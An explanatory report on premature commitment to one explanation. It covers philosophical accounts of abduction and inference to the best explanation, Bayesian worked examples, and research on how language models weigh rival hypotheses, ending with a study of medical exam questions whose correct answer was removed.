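# Premature commitment to one explanation in language models

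## Abduction, rival explanations and what it means to commit too early

Abduction is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. A doctor uses it to infer measles from a fever and a rash, and an engineer uses it to infer a faulty update from a crashed website. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, so it can be wrong even when every observation is right. Usually several hypotheses would explain the same evidence, and they are called rival hypotheses when they cannot all be true. Premature commitment means settling on one of them, in word or in action, while the evidence leaves the others too probable to ignore. Doctors call it premature closure when it concerns a diagnosis or a treatment plan.

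Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, now do a good deal of this reasoning. People ask them what a set of symptoms means, who broke into a network, or why a server went down. It is an open question whether training that rewards decisive answers makes the models drop rival explanations too soon. Answering it requires a standard for how a reasoner should treat rivals, which philosophers had debated for a century before language models existed.

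### Peirce, Harman and the steps of abduction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who end their friendship after a terrible row. Someone later sees them jogging together, and the natural conclusion is that they have made up. The premises don't guarantee this, as they would in a deduction, and nobody has the statistics on former friends who jog together that an induction would need. The conclusion rests on how well it would explain the jogging. It may no longer hold up if we learn that the two are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss, even though the original evidence hasn't changed. Unlike a valid deduction, which stays valid however many premises are added, an abductive conclusion can always be undermined by new information.

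The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word "abduction". In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, a text from 1903, he set out the form of the inference. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If a certain hypothesis, A, were true, C would be "a matter of course". So the observer has some reason to suspect A. The schema justifies only suspicion, and Peirce was explicit that an abduction asserts its conclusion only "problematically or conjecturally". He also often said that new ideas come from abduction, which fits the schema badly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts, Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of it beforehand. Frankfurt also considered reading the schema as a filter that picks out the ideas worth testing, but rejected this because endless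 hypotheses would pass. The filter reading still makes better sense of what Peirce wrote, provided that making a fact "a matter of course" takes more than implying it.

Gilbert Harman wanted something stronger. In a 1965 paper he introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" for the rule of accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals. Here the conclusion is that the hypothesis is true, and the price goes up accordingly. In a passage that *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* reproduces, Harman wrote that "one must be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses" before the inference is warranted. How to tell that one hypothesis is sufficiently better than another he left mostly open, mentioning simplicity, plausibility, explaining more and being less ad hoc. Peter Lipton, who did the most to develop the idea, added a condition.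 Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, restricts the rule to cases where the best available competitor is also "sufficiently good", since scientists sometimes decline to infer any of the hypotheses on offer. (Whether even that is enough, given that the true explanation may be missing from the list, is a further dispute.)

The word "abduction" is used both for suggesting a hypothesis to test and for justifying belief in it. Much premature commitment consists of finding a hypothesis worth testing and reporting it as a conclusion. Research on language models also uses the word for different things. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than sixty papers on abduction in these models. In some, the model picks an explanation from a fixed list, and in others it writes its own. The survey proposes sorting the work into two stages, generating hypotheses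 and selecting among them.

A reasoner can generate good explanations, select well among them and still go wrong in what it does next, so two stages are too few for this report. Peirce's later account of scientific method has the missing parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* describes an inquirer who makes a conjecture, deduces what else must be the case if it is true, and tests those predictions by experiment. If the predictions hold, the inquirer deduces and tests more of them. If they fail, the inquirer starts again with a new hypothesis. Combining this account with Harman's weighing of rivals gives five steps: generating candidates, weighing them, seeking evidence that would tell them apart, revising, and committing.

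Lipton's account of Ignaz Semmelweis contains all five. Semmelweis wanted to know why so many women who gave birth in his hospital contracted childbed fever, which was often fatal. His candidates were some influence affecting the whole district, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment. Then he noticed that almost all the sick women were in one of the two maternity wards. This counted against every candidate that applied equally to both wards, even though those candidates were logically compatible with the evidence. It also led him to a new candidate, the medical students who came straight from autopsies to examine women in that ward only. He had the students disinfect their hands, and the pattern of illness changed. If he had settled on overcrowding at the outset, he would have had no reason to ask about the students.

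### Three hypotheses and two observations

"Weighing" can be made exact. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence has come in, its posterior probability, from two ingredients. One is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis beforehand. The other is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. For competing hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ and evidence E:

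P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) / ( P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ) × P(Hₙ) )

The numerator multiplies a hypothesis's prior by its likelihood. The denominator sums this product over all hypotheses, so that the posteriors sum to one.

Suppose a shop's website starts failing, and the engineer on duty considers three explanations: a faulty software release, an overloaded database and a network fault. From past experience, the engineer gives them priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (all the numbers here are invented). The first observation is that the failures began within an hour of a release. This is more likely if the release is to blame, so the observation's likelihoods under the three explanations are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.40, 0.12 and 0.04, which add up to 0.56. Dividing each product by 0.56 gives posteriors of about 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07.

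Next the engineer withdraws the release, and the failures continue. That would be surprising if the release were the cause, so the likelihood is 0.1. It is 0.6 for the database and 0.3 for the network. Both are below 1 because either might have happened to recover around then. With the posteriors from the first round as priors, the same calculation gives 0.32 for the release, 0.58 for the database and 0.10 for the network.

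| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of first observation | Posterior after first | Likelihood of second observation | Posterior after second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Overloaded database | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Network fault | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The leader has changed. (The arithmetic assumes that exactly one of the three is true, and that within each hypothesis the two observations are independent.)

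An engineer who blames the release after the first observation has the ranking right at that point, but is wrong to treat a probability of 0.71 as certainty. There were nearly three chances in ten that the fault lay elsewhere, and withdrawing the release was an easy way to check. If the failures stop, which has a probability of about 0.78, the probability that the release is at fault rises to 0.83. If they continue, the database becomes the most likely cause. An engineer who names the leading explanation without checking is right 71 percent of the time, and one who checks first is right 77 percent of the time. The check is therefore worth making whenever the loss it causes is less than about six percent of the loss from a wrong answer. That is nearly always true for a website but may not be for a biopsy, so no single threshold for "too probable to ignore" will fit both. Peirce called this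 kind of calculation the economy of research.

Overstated confidence also distorts later judgments. Suppose an engineer has seen the same first observation but gives the release a probability of 0.95, with the remaining 0.05 split between the other two explanations in the same proportion as before. After the failed withdrawal, this engineer still gives the release 0.78, while the evidence supports 0.32. An engineer who gives the release a probability of 1 and its rivals zero can never correct this by Bayes' rule, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

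The rule also shows where a reasoner can fail without being stubborn. To apply it, the reasoner must estimate likelihoods, which means working out what it would expect to see if each hypothesis were true. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, found that language models are weak at this. They gave seven models simulated organisms, each with twenty genes under invented names and one hidden fault. A model could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effects, and then had to name the fault. For 43 of the 60 organisms, at least one wrong fault fitted the initial symptoms and an available experiment could rule it out. The model ran such an experiment before committing in 91 percent of the sessions on those organisms, but named the right fault in only 30 percent of them.

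The researchers then replayed recorded investigations to the models with different amounts of help. Given two competing faults and the result each predicted for every experiment, the models chose correctly 88 to 100 percent of the time. When the researchers removed only the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 percent. The models could compare likelihoods they were given but had trouble producing their own. They also misread uninformative results. When the two predicted readings differed by less than the measurement noise, the evidence favoured neither fault, and under Bayes' rule the models should not have changed their view. They usually picked the fault whose prediction was numerically nearer. The gene names were invented, so the models could not use what they had read about real genes. The gap may well be smaller in medicine or engineering, where much of a likelihood comes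 from background knowledge. Still, these results mean that a wrong diagnosis alone is poor evidence that a model settled on an explanation too early.

Having a model write down more candidate explanations doesn't help much either. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of models that fail to let go of a wrong hypothesis, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 4.7 percent of the time when it kept a single hypothesis and 19.1 percent when it kept five, so it still failed in about four cases out of five. The paper describes the effect as unstable and concludes that listing hypotheses is different from tracking their posterior probabilities.

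### Naming, overconfidence, stopping and missing a rival

People discussing premature commitment tend to confuse four things, and the engineer with the broken website can do any one of them without doing the others.

Naming one answer is the most visible form of early commitment and the least culpable. If asked for a best guess after the first observation, the engineer should say "the release", because any other single answer is more likely to be wrong. Inquiry also needs such guesses, since we have to adopt a hypothesis provisionally to deduce predictions from it. Peirce wrote that an argument is "none the less logical for being weak", provided it isn't presented as stronger than it is. Even acting on the leading hypothesis can be sensible. Withdrawing the release is quick and reversible, and it also tests the hypothesis. An exam that forces a choice and records only that choice therefore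 can't detect premature commitment, because a careful engineer and a rash one would give the same answer.

Overconfidence means being more confident than the evidence supports, as when an engineer says 95 percent and the evidence supports 71. Over many cases, it shows up as poor calibration, meaning that stated confidence does not match the share of answers that turn out right. It is separate from how long one keeps looking, since an engineer who says 95 percent may still run every check in the manual, and another who correctly says 71 percent may stop looking.

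In *Additament to the Article A Neglected Argument for the Reality of God* (1908), Peirce thought the hypothesis of God's reality so plausible to anyone who mused on it freely that there was "great danger that the investigation will stop at this first stage". He counted that plausibility as real evidence, and of no small weight, but complained that it makes people indifferent to further proof. Whether stopping is premature depends on what further evidence was available and how hard it would have been to get, so one needs a record of the investigation, as well as the verdict, to judge that.

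However, a log with many experiments and a successful repair can look like patient inquiry even when the model has stopped considering other explanations. In one session that Gogleva and colleagues describe, the model suspected a gene labelled G008 and tested it in three directions. Each result fitted the true fault better than it fitted G008. The model ran another fourteen experiments and still named G008. It also restored the organism to health, because changing a gene downstream of a fault can compensate for it.

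A rival explanation can also be missing because nobody thought of it. Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, imagines a library detective who watches a student called Tom hide a book under his coat and walk out with it. The detective knows Tom well and testifies that Tom stole it. Tom's mother later testifies that Tom was thousands of miles away that day and has an identical twin, Buck. In the story she is lying and Tom is guilty, and Harman is interested in whether the detective *knows* that Tom is guilty. Before the mother speaks, the detective has never considered a twin, so he has no prior for that hypothesis that evidence could raise. Calibrating his confidence over the suspects he had listed wouldn't add Buck, and neither would more evidence of the kind he already had. The fault, if there is one, lies in generating hypotheses rather than in weighing them.

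Premature commitment, in the strict sense, means claiming more than the evidence supports or closing the inquiry while serious work remains. Failing to think of a rival explanation is a different error, but it can produce the same wrong answer, and it is often impossible to tell from a single response which has happened.

Not all researchers define premature commitment this way. *TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of topological puzzles, uses the term when a model starts from a provably incorrect move or assumption and persists with it for several steps. That suits puzzles, where a checker can identify wrong moves. Outside puzzles, whether someone committed too early would oddly depend on how things turned out. But the engineer who closes the case at 0.71 does so too early even if the release was at fault, and one who follows the evidence to 0.98 hasn't committed too early even if the conclusion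 turns out to be wrong.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. The release might be named as the cause in 71 runs out of 100, or in all 100, and someone who reads only one of those answers can't tell which. The spread of answers over many runs also need not match the confidence expressed in any one answer.

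Many models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer, and each new token depends on what the model has already written. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) uses this to propose a simple theory of how a model might become locked into its first hypothesis. First, the model samples an initial hypothesis. Then it writes its reasoning with that hypothesis in the context, which makes text that agrees with the hypothesis more probable than text that contradicts it. Finally, it gives an answer and a confidence level. If this theory were complete, the reasoning would be a defence of the first guess.

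It is an idealization, and at least one measurement fits it poorly. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) took 24 problems for each of three models, cut the reasoning at every tenth of its length, had the model continue sixteen times from each cut, and counted how many continuations ended in the original solution. The typical share first reached 90 percent between 40 and 80 percent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and the size of the problem. These models settled on their answers gradually. However, the problems have more than one valid solution, so settling on one does not in itself mean ignoring a rival that might be true, and the results could differ for a diagnosis.

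The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model, and three methods matter here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example responses and make the model more likely to write similar ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In its simplest form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so "certainly the release" and "probably the release,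 but check the database" get the same reward if the release was at fault, and abstention, saying that the evidence doesn't settle the question, gets none.

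## When accepting the best explanation is justified

Applying Harman's rule of accepting the best explanation requires knowing what makes one explanation better than another and which rivals an explanation must beat. Harman said little about either, and philosophers have argued about both ever since. A language model could rank the explanations on its list perfectly and still have too little reason to accept the top one as true.

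### Lovely explanations and likely ones

Lipton pointed out that "the best explanation" can mean either the likeliest one, which the evidence supports most strongly, or the "loveliest", which would provide the most understanding if it were true. The likeliest explanation may not be the loveliest. For example, "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power" is very likely true but explains almost nothing. A good conspiracy theory would explain dozens of odd facts, but it is almost certainly false.

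If "best" means most likely, Harman's rule is trivial, because we would already need to know which explanation is most likely before we could apply it. Lipton instead took "best" to mean "loveliest", the explanation that would provide the most understanding if it were true, and claimed that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. This makes the rule informative, but it also means the rule can be wrong. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) discusses a counterexample that Elliott proposed in 2021. Astronomers explain why we can see very distant stars by saying that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and light has a constant speed, so their light has had time to reach us. A creationist might say instead that the universe is under 10,000 years old and that light used to be much faster. Either explanation, if true, would fully account for why we see the stars, so the astronomers'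 explanation can't be better because of the understanding it would provide.

Most philosophers instead follow Harman and judge explanations by a list of virtues, such as how much a hypothesis explains, how few new things it posits and how well it fits what we already know. The astronomers' explanation is clearly the best by these standards. But Dellsén doubts that more of a virtue is always better. The biologist Francis Crick thought parsimony was useful in physics but dangerous in biology. People also seem to overrate explanations they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations, and other studies in which people overestimated the chances of a possible event just because they could explain it. The feeling that a hypothesis makes everything fit is some evidence for it, but probably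 weaker evidence than it seems.

### The best of a bad lot

The most influential objections to Harman's rule come from Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He grants that we can rank explanations well, but points out that we can rank only the hypotheses somebody has thought of. Believing a hypothesis means at least thinking it more likely true than false. So before we can believe the best hypothesis on the list, we must already think the truth is more likely to be on the list than off it. Comparing the candidates with one another gives us no reason to think that, so our selection, van Fraassen wrote, "may well be the best of a bad lot".

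A complete list of possible explanations wouldn't justify accepting the best one either. In a race between six horses, the favorite may have little more than a one in six chance of winning.

One defense of the step from "best" to "true" that van Fraassen considered is that we may have a talent for thinking of the right hypotheses. He found no support for this in evolution, which selected our ancestors for survival rather than for guessing well about things like quarks. Stathis Psillos, who defends inference to the best explanation, challenged him to show that the truth usually lies outside the hypotheses we consider. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues reply in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that he doesn't need to show this, because anyone who wants to infer that the best candidate is true must give a reason to think that the truth is among the candidates.

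Or perhaps we simply have to choose. Van Fraassen replied that circumstances can force us to act on the best available option but can't force us to believe that it is a good one. A walker trapped in the mountains may jump a crevasse because staying the night would mean almost certain death. Her jump doesn't show that she expected to make it. If a princess has to open one of several doors, and there may be a tiger behind every one, her choice reveals even less. (Researchers who remove the right option from a medical exam question put a language model in much the same position.)

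Kyle Stanford's historical work makes it harder to dismiss the bad lot as merely the risk of error that comes with any inference beyond the evidence. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that later generations accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence they had. In Dellsén's example, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a false theory of heredity. The chromosome theory, which arguably explains heredity better than any of theirs, arrived only in the early twentieth century.

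In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams proposed that an unseen planet caused the oddities in Uranus's orbit, and astronomers found Neptune. In 1859, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The explanation was reasonable, but no such planet exists. The correct explanation was general relativity, which nobody would think of for another half-century.

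Some defenders think the rule of accepting the best explanation can stand as it is. Lipton suggested comparing a hypothesis with its own negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén shows in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* that this comparison favors any hypothesis that accounts for the evidence, however silly. If you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables, "someone broke in" explains all of this and "nobody broke in" explains none of it, but any other story that accounted for the mess would also explain it better than its own negation.

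Lipton also argued that nobody can rank theories well without true background beliefs, and that scientists must have reached those beliefs by inferring the best explanation. He concluded that scientists who rank theories well must also be good at coming up with true ones. Dellsén answers that a ranking can be reliable relative to false background beliefs. When Alfred Wegener proposed in the early twentieth century that continents drift, geologists ranked his theory below the theory that continents stay put. That ranking was right given the geophysics of the day, which was wrong.

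Jonah Schupbach defends inference to the best explanation differently. In his view, a form of inference should preserve the quality of its inputs, so the rule is not at fault if someone applies it to a bad list of candidate explanations. Deduction, similarly, is not at fault when false premises lead to a false conclusion. He may well be right about the rule, but the person using it still has to know whether the list is any good before believing the best explanation on it.

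I find it more promising to change the rule, and there are several ways to do so.

One way to justify accepting the best explanation is to infer only that it is closer to the truth than its rivals, as Theo Kuipers proposes. Lipton instead required the best explanation to be "good enough". But scientists must have thought the theories they accepted and later discarded were good enough too.

Dellsén prefers to consider how a hypothesis has fared over time. As evidence accumulates, it becomes less plausible that some other hypothesis could explain all of it equally well. Repeated failures to find a better explanation also make such a rival less plausible. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, reaches a similar conclusion by requiring justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations before anyone applies the rule, which means the inference comes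 relatively late in inquiry.

If this is right, then failing to find rival explanations is itself evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search was. If a model only lists ten versions of the same idea, its failure to find a rival is weak evidence.

### The catch-all and its missing likelihood

A simple way to include the chance of a bad lot in Bayes' rule is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is true. This makes the list complete by definition, and the catch-all's prior can come from experience. If one in ten past website failures had a cause that nobody listed at the start, 0.1 is a reasonable prior.

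The catch-all's likelihood is much harder to calculate. It is the average probability of the evidence across all unlisted explanations, with each explanation weighted by its probability given that the truth is off the list. But we could only do this calculation for explanations we had thought of, and those would belong on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of special relativity and its rival, Lorentz's ether theory, where the hypothesis that neither theory is true makes no concrete predictions.

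The failing website example shows how much the results depend on the missing number. If the catch-all has a prior of 0.1, the priors of the release, the database and the network shrink to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The failures began soon after a release and continued after the engineer withdrew it. The table gives the results for two guesses at the missing number, which is the joint probability of these observations if the cause is something unlisted.

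| Probability of both observations under the catch-all | Release | Database | Network | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

With the low guess, unlisted causes are almost negligible, and with the high one they are the leading possibility. In both rows, though, the database is 1.8 times as probable as the release. The probability given to the catch-all affects the absolute probability of each listed hypothesis but not how the listed hypotheses compare with each other. This is why Dellsén thinks inference to the best explanation, in its standard form, supports only comparative conclusions. Those are enough for choosing a working hypothesis and deciding what to test next.

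The catch-all hypothesis, that the true explanation is not on the list, is useful even without an exact likelihood. When every listed explanation makes an observation very improbable, that is a reason to suspect the list is incomplete, unless unlisted explanations would make the observation even less probable.

Even a complete list may contain too many good candidates for any one of them to be believable. Dellsén's example is the origin of life. The best explanation is arguably that life began with self-replicating RNA, but other nucleic acids, called PNA, TNA and GNA, are plausible alternatives. He suggests inferring what the leading explanations have in common, which here is that life began with some nucleic acid. In the original website example, the final probabilities were 0.58 for the database and 0.32 for the release. If a network fault would be the supplier's problem, the engineer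 can already say with a probability of 0.90 that the fault is the shop's own, without settling on either cause.

### A bonus for explaining well

Harman's rule may have been meant only to raise the probability of a hypothesis that explains the evidence well, not to produce outright belief in it. Van Fraassen's second argument, which is against this version, is that explanation adds nothing if the increase is just what Bayes' rule gives, and that a larger increase leaves the reasoner open to a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

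In his story, a man called Peter is about to watch someone toss a die of unknown bias. Peter gives equal probability to ten hypotheses, which put the chance of an ace at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. By Bayes' rule, four aces in a row should raise his probability of a fifth to 0.87. Then a preacher persuades him to give extra probability to hypotheses that explain the results well. A die that always lands ace is the best explanation of a run of aces, so Peter now plans to raise his probability to 0.90 instead.

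Before the first toss, a friend sells Peter three bets at prices that Peter considers fair:

- $10,000 if the first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not, for $325.05
- $1,300 if the first four tosses are not all aces, for $970.67
- $300 if the first four tosses are all aces, for $76.00

Peter has paid $1,371.72. If the first four tosses are not all aces, he collects $1,300 and has lost $71.72. If all four are aces, he collects $300, and the friend offers to buy back the first bet. That bet now pays $10,000 if the next toss isn't an ace, which Peter considers 10 percent likely, so he sells it for $1,000. He has again received $1,300 in total and lost $71.72. Under Bayes' rule he would have asked about $1,283 for that bet and finished $211 ahead in this case. Peter loses because he buys at one set of probabilities and plans to sell at another, and he could have worked out the loss before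 the first toss.

Van Fraassen thought it irrational to commit oneself to a *rule* of believing things because they explain well, but not to believe a particular thing for that reason.

Igor Douven has defended such a rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, as Bayes' rule does, adds a bonus to the product for the best explanation, and then divides by the new total:

new P(Hᵢ) = ( P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) + bᵢ ) / ( sum of the same expression over all hypotheses )

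Here bᵢ is positive for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence and zero for the others. Suppose the engineer gives a bonus of 0.1 to whichever explanation makes the latest observation most likely. After the first observation, the products are 0.40, 0.12 and 0.04. The bonus raises the first to 0.50 and the total from 0.56 to 0.66, so the release's probability is 0.76 instead of 0.71.

| Hypothesis | Bayes, after first observation | Bonus, after first | Bayes, after second | Bonus, after second |
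|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Overloaded database | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Network fault | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The danger comes from combining the bonus with a fixed stopping point. Under Bayes' rule, an engineer who closes a case once an explanation reaches a probability of 0.75 would keep looking after the first observation. With the bonus, the same engineer blames the release after that observation and never finds out that withdrawing it doesn't help. The bonus doesn't make the engineer stubborn, because an engineer who went on to the second observation would switch to blaming the database faster than under Bayes' rule.

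Douven accepts that his rule allows a sure loss but thinks its benefits may outweigh that. He simulated reasoners who had to identify a coin by flipping it, knowing that its probability of heads was one of 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. They named a hypothesis once its probability reached 0.9. Those who used the bonus typically reached the right answer sooner but also made more mistakes. The bonus could therefore be worth using when speed matters a lot and mistakes do little harm.

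In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Douven's 2022 book *The Art of Abduction*, Dellsén doubts that the simulations are about explanation. The bonus always goes to the hypothesis that Bayes' rule already ranks highest, so one could apparently get the same results by using Bayes' rule and stopping at a lower probability. At the first step of the website example, stopping at 0.75 with the bonus is equivalent to stopping at 0.71 without it. Over many rounds the match may not be exact, because each bonus carries over into the next prior. Dellsén adds that coins are an easy case, because a reasoner who becomes too confident about a coin can flip it again, while a scientist may need a new experiment to discover the mistake.

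### Explanation as a way of estimating probabilities

Most philosophers who want to keep both inference to the best explanation and Bayes' rule no longer give a hypothesis extra probability for being the best explanation. Samir Okasha describes a doctor who examines an injured child and suspects either a pulled muscle or a torn ligament. She favors the torn ligament because children of that age rarely pull muscles but often tear ligaments, and because the symptoms are just what a torn ligament would produce. Her first reason is about priors and her second is about likelihoods, so she has reasoned roughly as Bayes' rule requires without calculating anything.

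Lipton similarly held that people find probabilities hard to estimate, and that asking how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence helps them do it. Leah Henderson goes further and argues that Bayes' rule itself tends to favor good explanations. Suppose one theory predicts exactly what we observe, while another has a parameter with ten equally probable values, only one of which yields that result. The observation has a likelihood of 1 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second. The first theory explains the observation better because it needs no fine-tuning, and the observation also supports it more strongly.

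On these views, the priors and likelihoods already reflect a hypothesis's explanatory merit, so adding it again would count it twice. William Roche and Elliott Sober have argued that explanation is irrelevant as evidence, because once we know the evidence, learning that a hypothesis explains it adds no further support. But explanatory thinking may still have helped to set the probabilities.

This compatibilism seems right as a description of good reasoning, though it justifies less than Harman wanted. The doctor has shown that a torn ligament is more probable than a pulled muscle. That justifies examining the ligament first, but it doesn't show that the ligament is torn. The approach also requires judging what one would expect to see if a hypothesis were true, and Gogleva and colleagues found language models weak at this step.

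### Keeping several hypotheses at work

In 1890 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin recommended searching for explanations by keeping several hypotheses in mind before accepting one. He described how an investigator thinks of an explanation early on, grows fond of it, and starts to notice the facts that fit. Calling it a "working hypothesis" gives little protection, because a single working hypothesis easily turns into a ruling one. Keeping several is meant to stop the investigator from becoming attached to just one, and each hypothesis suggests observations that the others would not.

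Chamberlin also warned that several causes may act together. Geologists argued over whether rivers, glaciers or movements of the earth's crust had formed the basins of the Great Lakes, when all three might have contributed. The website calculation assumed exactly one cause, which ruled out this possibility. An engineer who relied on that assumption could find the overloaded database and miss the faulty release that was overloading it.

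In 1964, the biophysicist John Platt turned Chamberlin's advice into a procedure he called "strong inference". The investigator lists alternative hypotheses, designs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt thought molecular biology was advancing so quickly because its researchers routinely worked this way.

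In Bayesian terms, Platt's advice is to look for observations whose likelihoods differ sharply between the rival explanations. Withdrawing the release is a good test because continued failures are six times as likely if the database is to blame as they are if the release is. Rereading the error messages would not help if all three faults produce the same messages. Few real experiments rule out a hypothesis completely, and the release still had a 0.32 probability of being the cause after the failures continued. Eliminating all but one explanation establishes the remaining one only if the original list included the true explanation.

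### Whether language models perform abduction at all

All of this assumes that standards for abduction apply to language models. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that these models only appear to perform abduction. A model samples tokens from probabilities learned from text, much of which consists of people explaining things. Its output therefore has the form of an explanation, but on their view the model has inferred nothing and can't check whether what it wrote is true.

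One example from Floridi and colleagues is a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then concludes that "based on your description" the battery is the most likely cause, although the user has described almost nothing. Floridi and colleagues say the model writes this because people often end such answers by picking a cause. They use the term "over-abduction" for the general tendency of models to guess where a person might say that more information is needed.

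The argument from token prediction is weaker than it looks, because knowing that a system produces its output one token at a time reveals little about the computation that selects each token. That computation could in principle include comparing hypotheses. Floridi and colleagues themselves note that whether a process counts as random can depend on the level at which one describes it. The same seems true of whether it counts as inference, since a description of human reasoning in terms of neurons firing wouldn't mention hypotheses either.

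The sceptics' view also seems hard to falsify. When a model does badly on an unfamiliar problem, they take this to show that it lacks real reasoning, and when it does better than people, they suggest that it had seen similar problems in training. Much of the brittleness they cite comes from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, and models have become far more capable since. The simulated organisms of Gogleva and colleagues are a fairer test, because their genes are invented and no model could have read about them. The models succeeded at comparing two faults from stated predictions, which is hard to explain as repeating familiar explanations. However, they had trouble producing such predictions, which supports the sceptics on that part of the process.

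Floridi and colleagues have a stronger argument about checking. A model that only writes text can't inspect the car, but neither can a mechanic on the telephone, and many models now work as agents that run tests and read the results. Floridi and colleagues reply that needing such additions proves their point. It does show that the model alone can't complete an inquiry, but a scientist without a laboratory can't either.

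Researchers can measure over-abduction by checking whether a model guesses when it should ask for more information, whatever they think is going on inside the model.

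## Medical questions with the right answer removed

Medicine is a good field for testing whether a model guesses when it should ask, because doctors have long studied premature closure in themselves. In 2005, Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon analysed 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* reports that the cases came from autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Graber and colleagues distinguished errors that were nobody's fault, failures of the system around the doctor, and errors in the doctor's thinking. Thinking errors played a part in about three quarters of the cases, and premature closure was the most common of them. The sample included only cases that had gone wrong, so the study can't show how often a doctor who settles on a diagnosis early is right.

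Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) applied the term to language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They define it as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", which covers any answer or advice a model gives when it should have asked a question, abstained, sent the patient to urgent care or refused. This definition is broader than settling on one hypothesis too early, and some of their results depend on the difference.

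### Exams without a right answer

Handler and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA, which follows the style of US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set, leaving only wrong ones. They then mixed the altered and unaltered questions without telling the models which were which. A model could pick an option or abstain by returning an empty choice.

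Deleting the right option builds a bad lot by design. A model that knows the answer should notice that it is missing and abstain.

The five models picked a wrong option on 55 to 81 percent of the altered MedQA questions and 53 to 82 percent of the altered AfriMed-QA questions. The table also gives results for two sets of open-ended questions. Each cell shows the percentage of premature closure under the ordinary instructions, followed by the percentage with an added safety prompt.

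| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA | Adversarial | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 77 → 62 | 34 → 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 68 → 47 | 74 → 54 | 21 → 16 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 73 → 34 | 90 → 76 | 24 → 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 74 → 48 | 91 → 82 | 45 → 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 82 → 66 | 59 → 51 | 25 → 19 |

On the exams, the safety prompt told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. Wrong choices fell from about 70 percent to 48 percent on average. Four of the models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on the unaltered questions. Grok 3 improved the most but lost more accuracy on those questions, so part of its improvement came from a greater reluctance to answer any question.

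### How much of this is the exam format?

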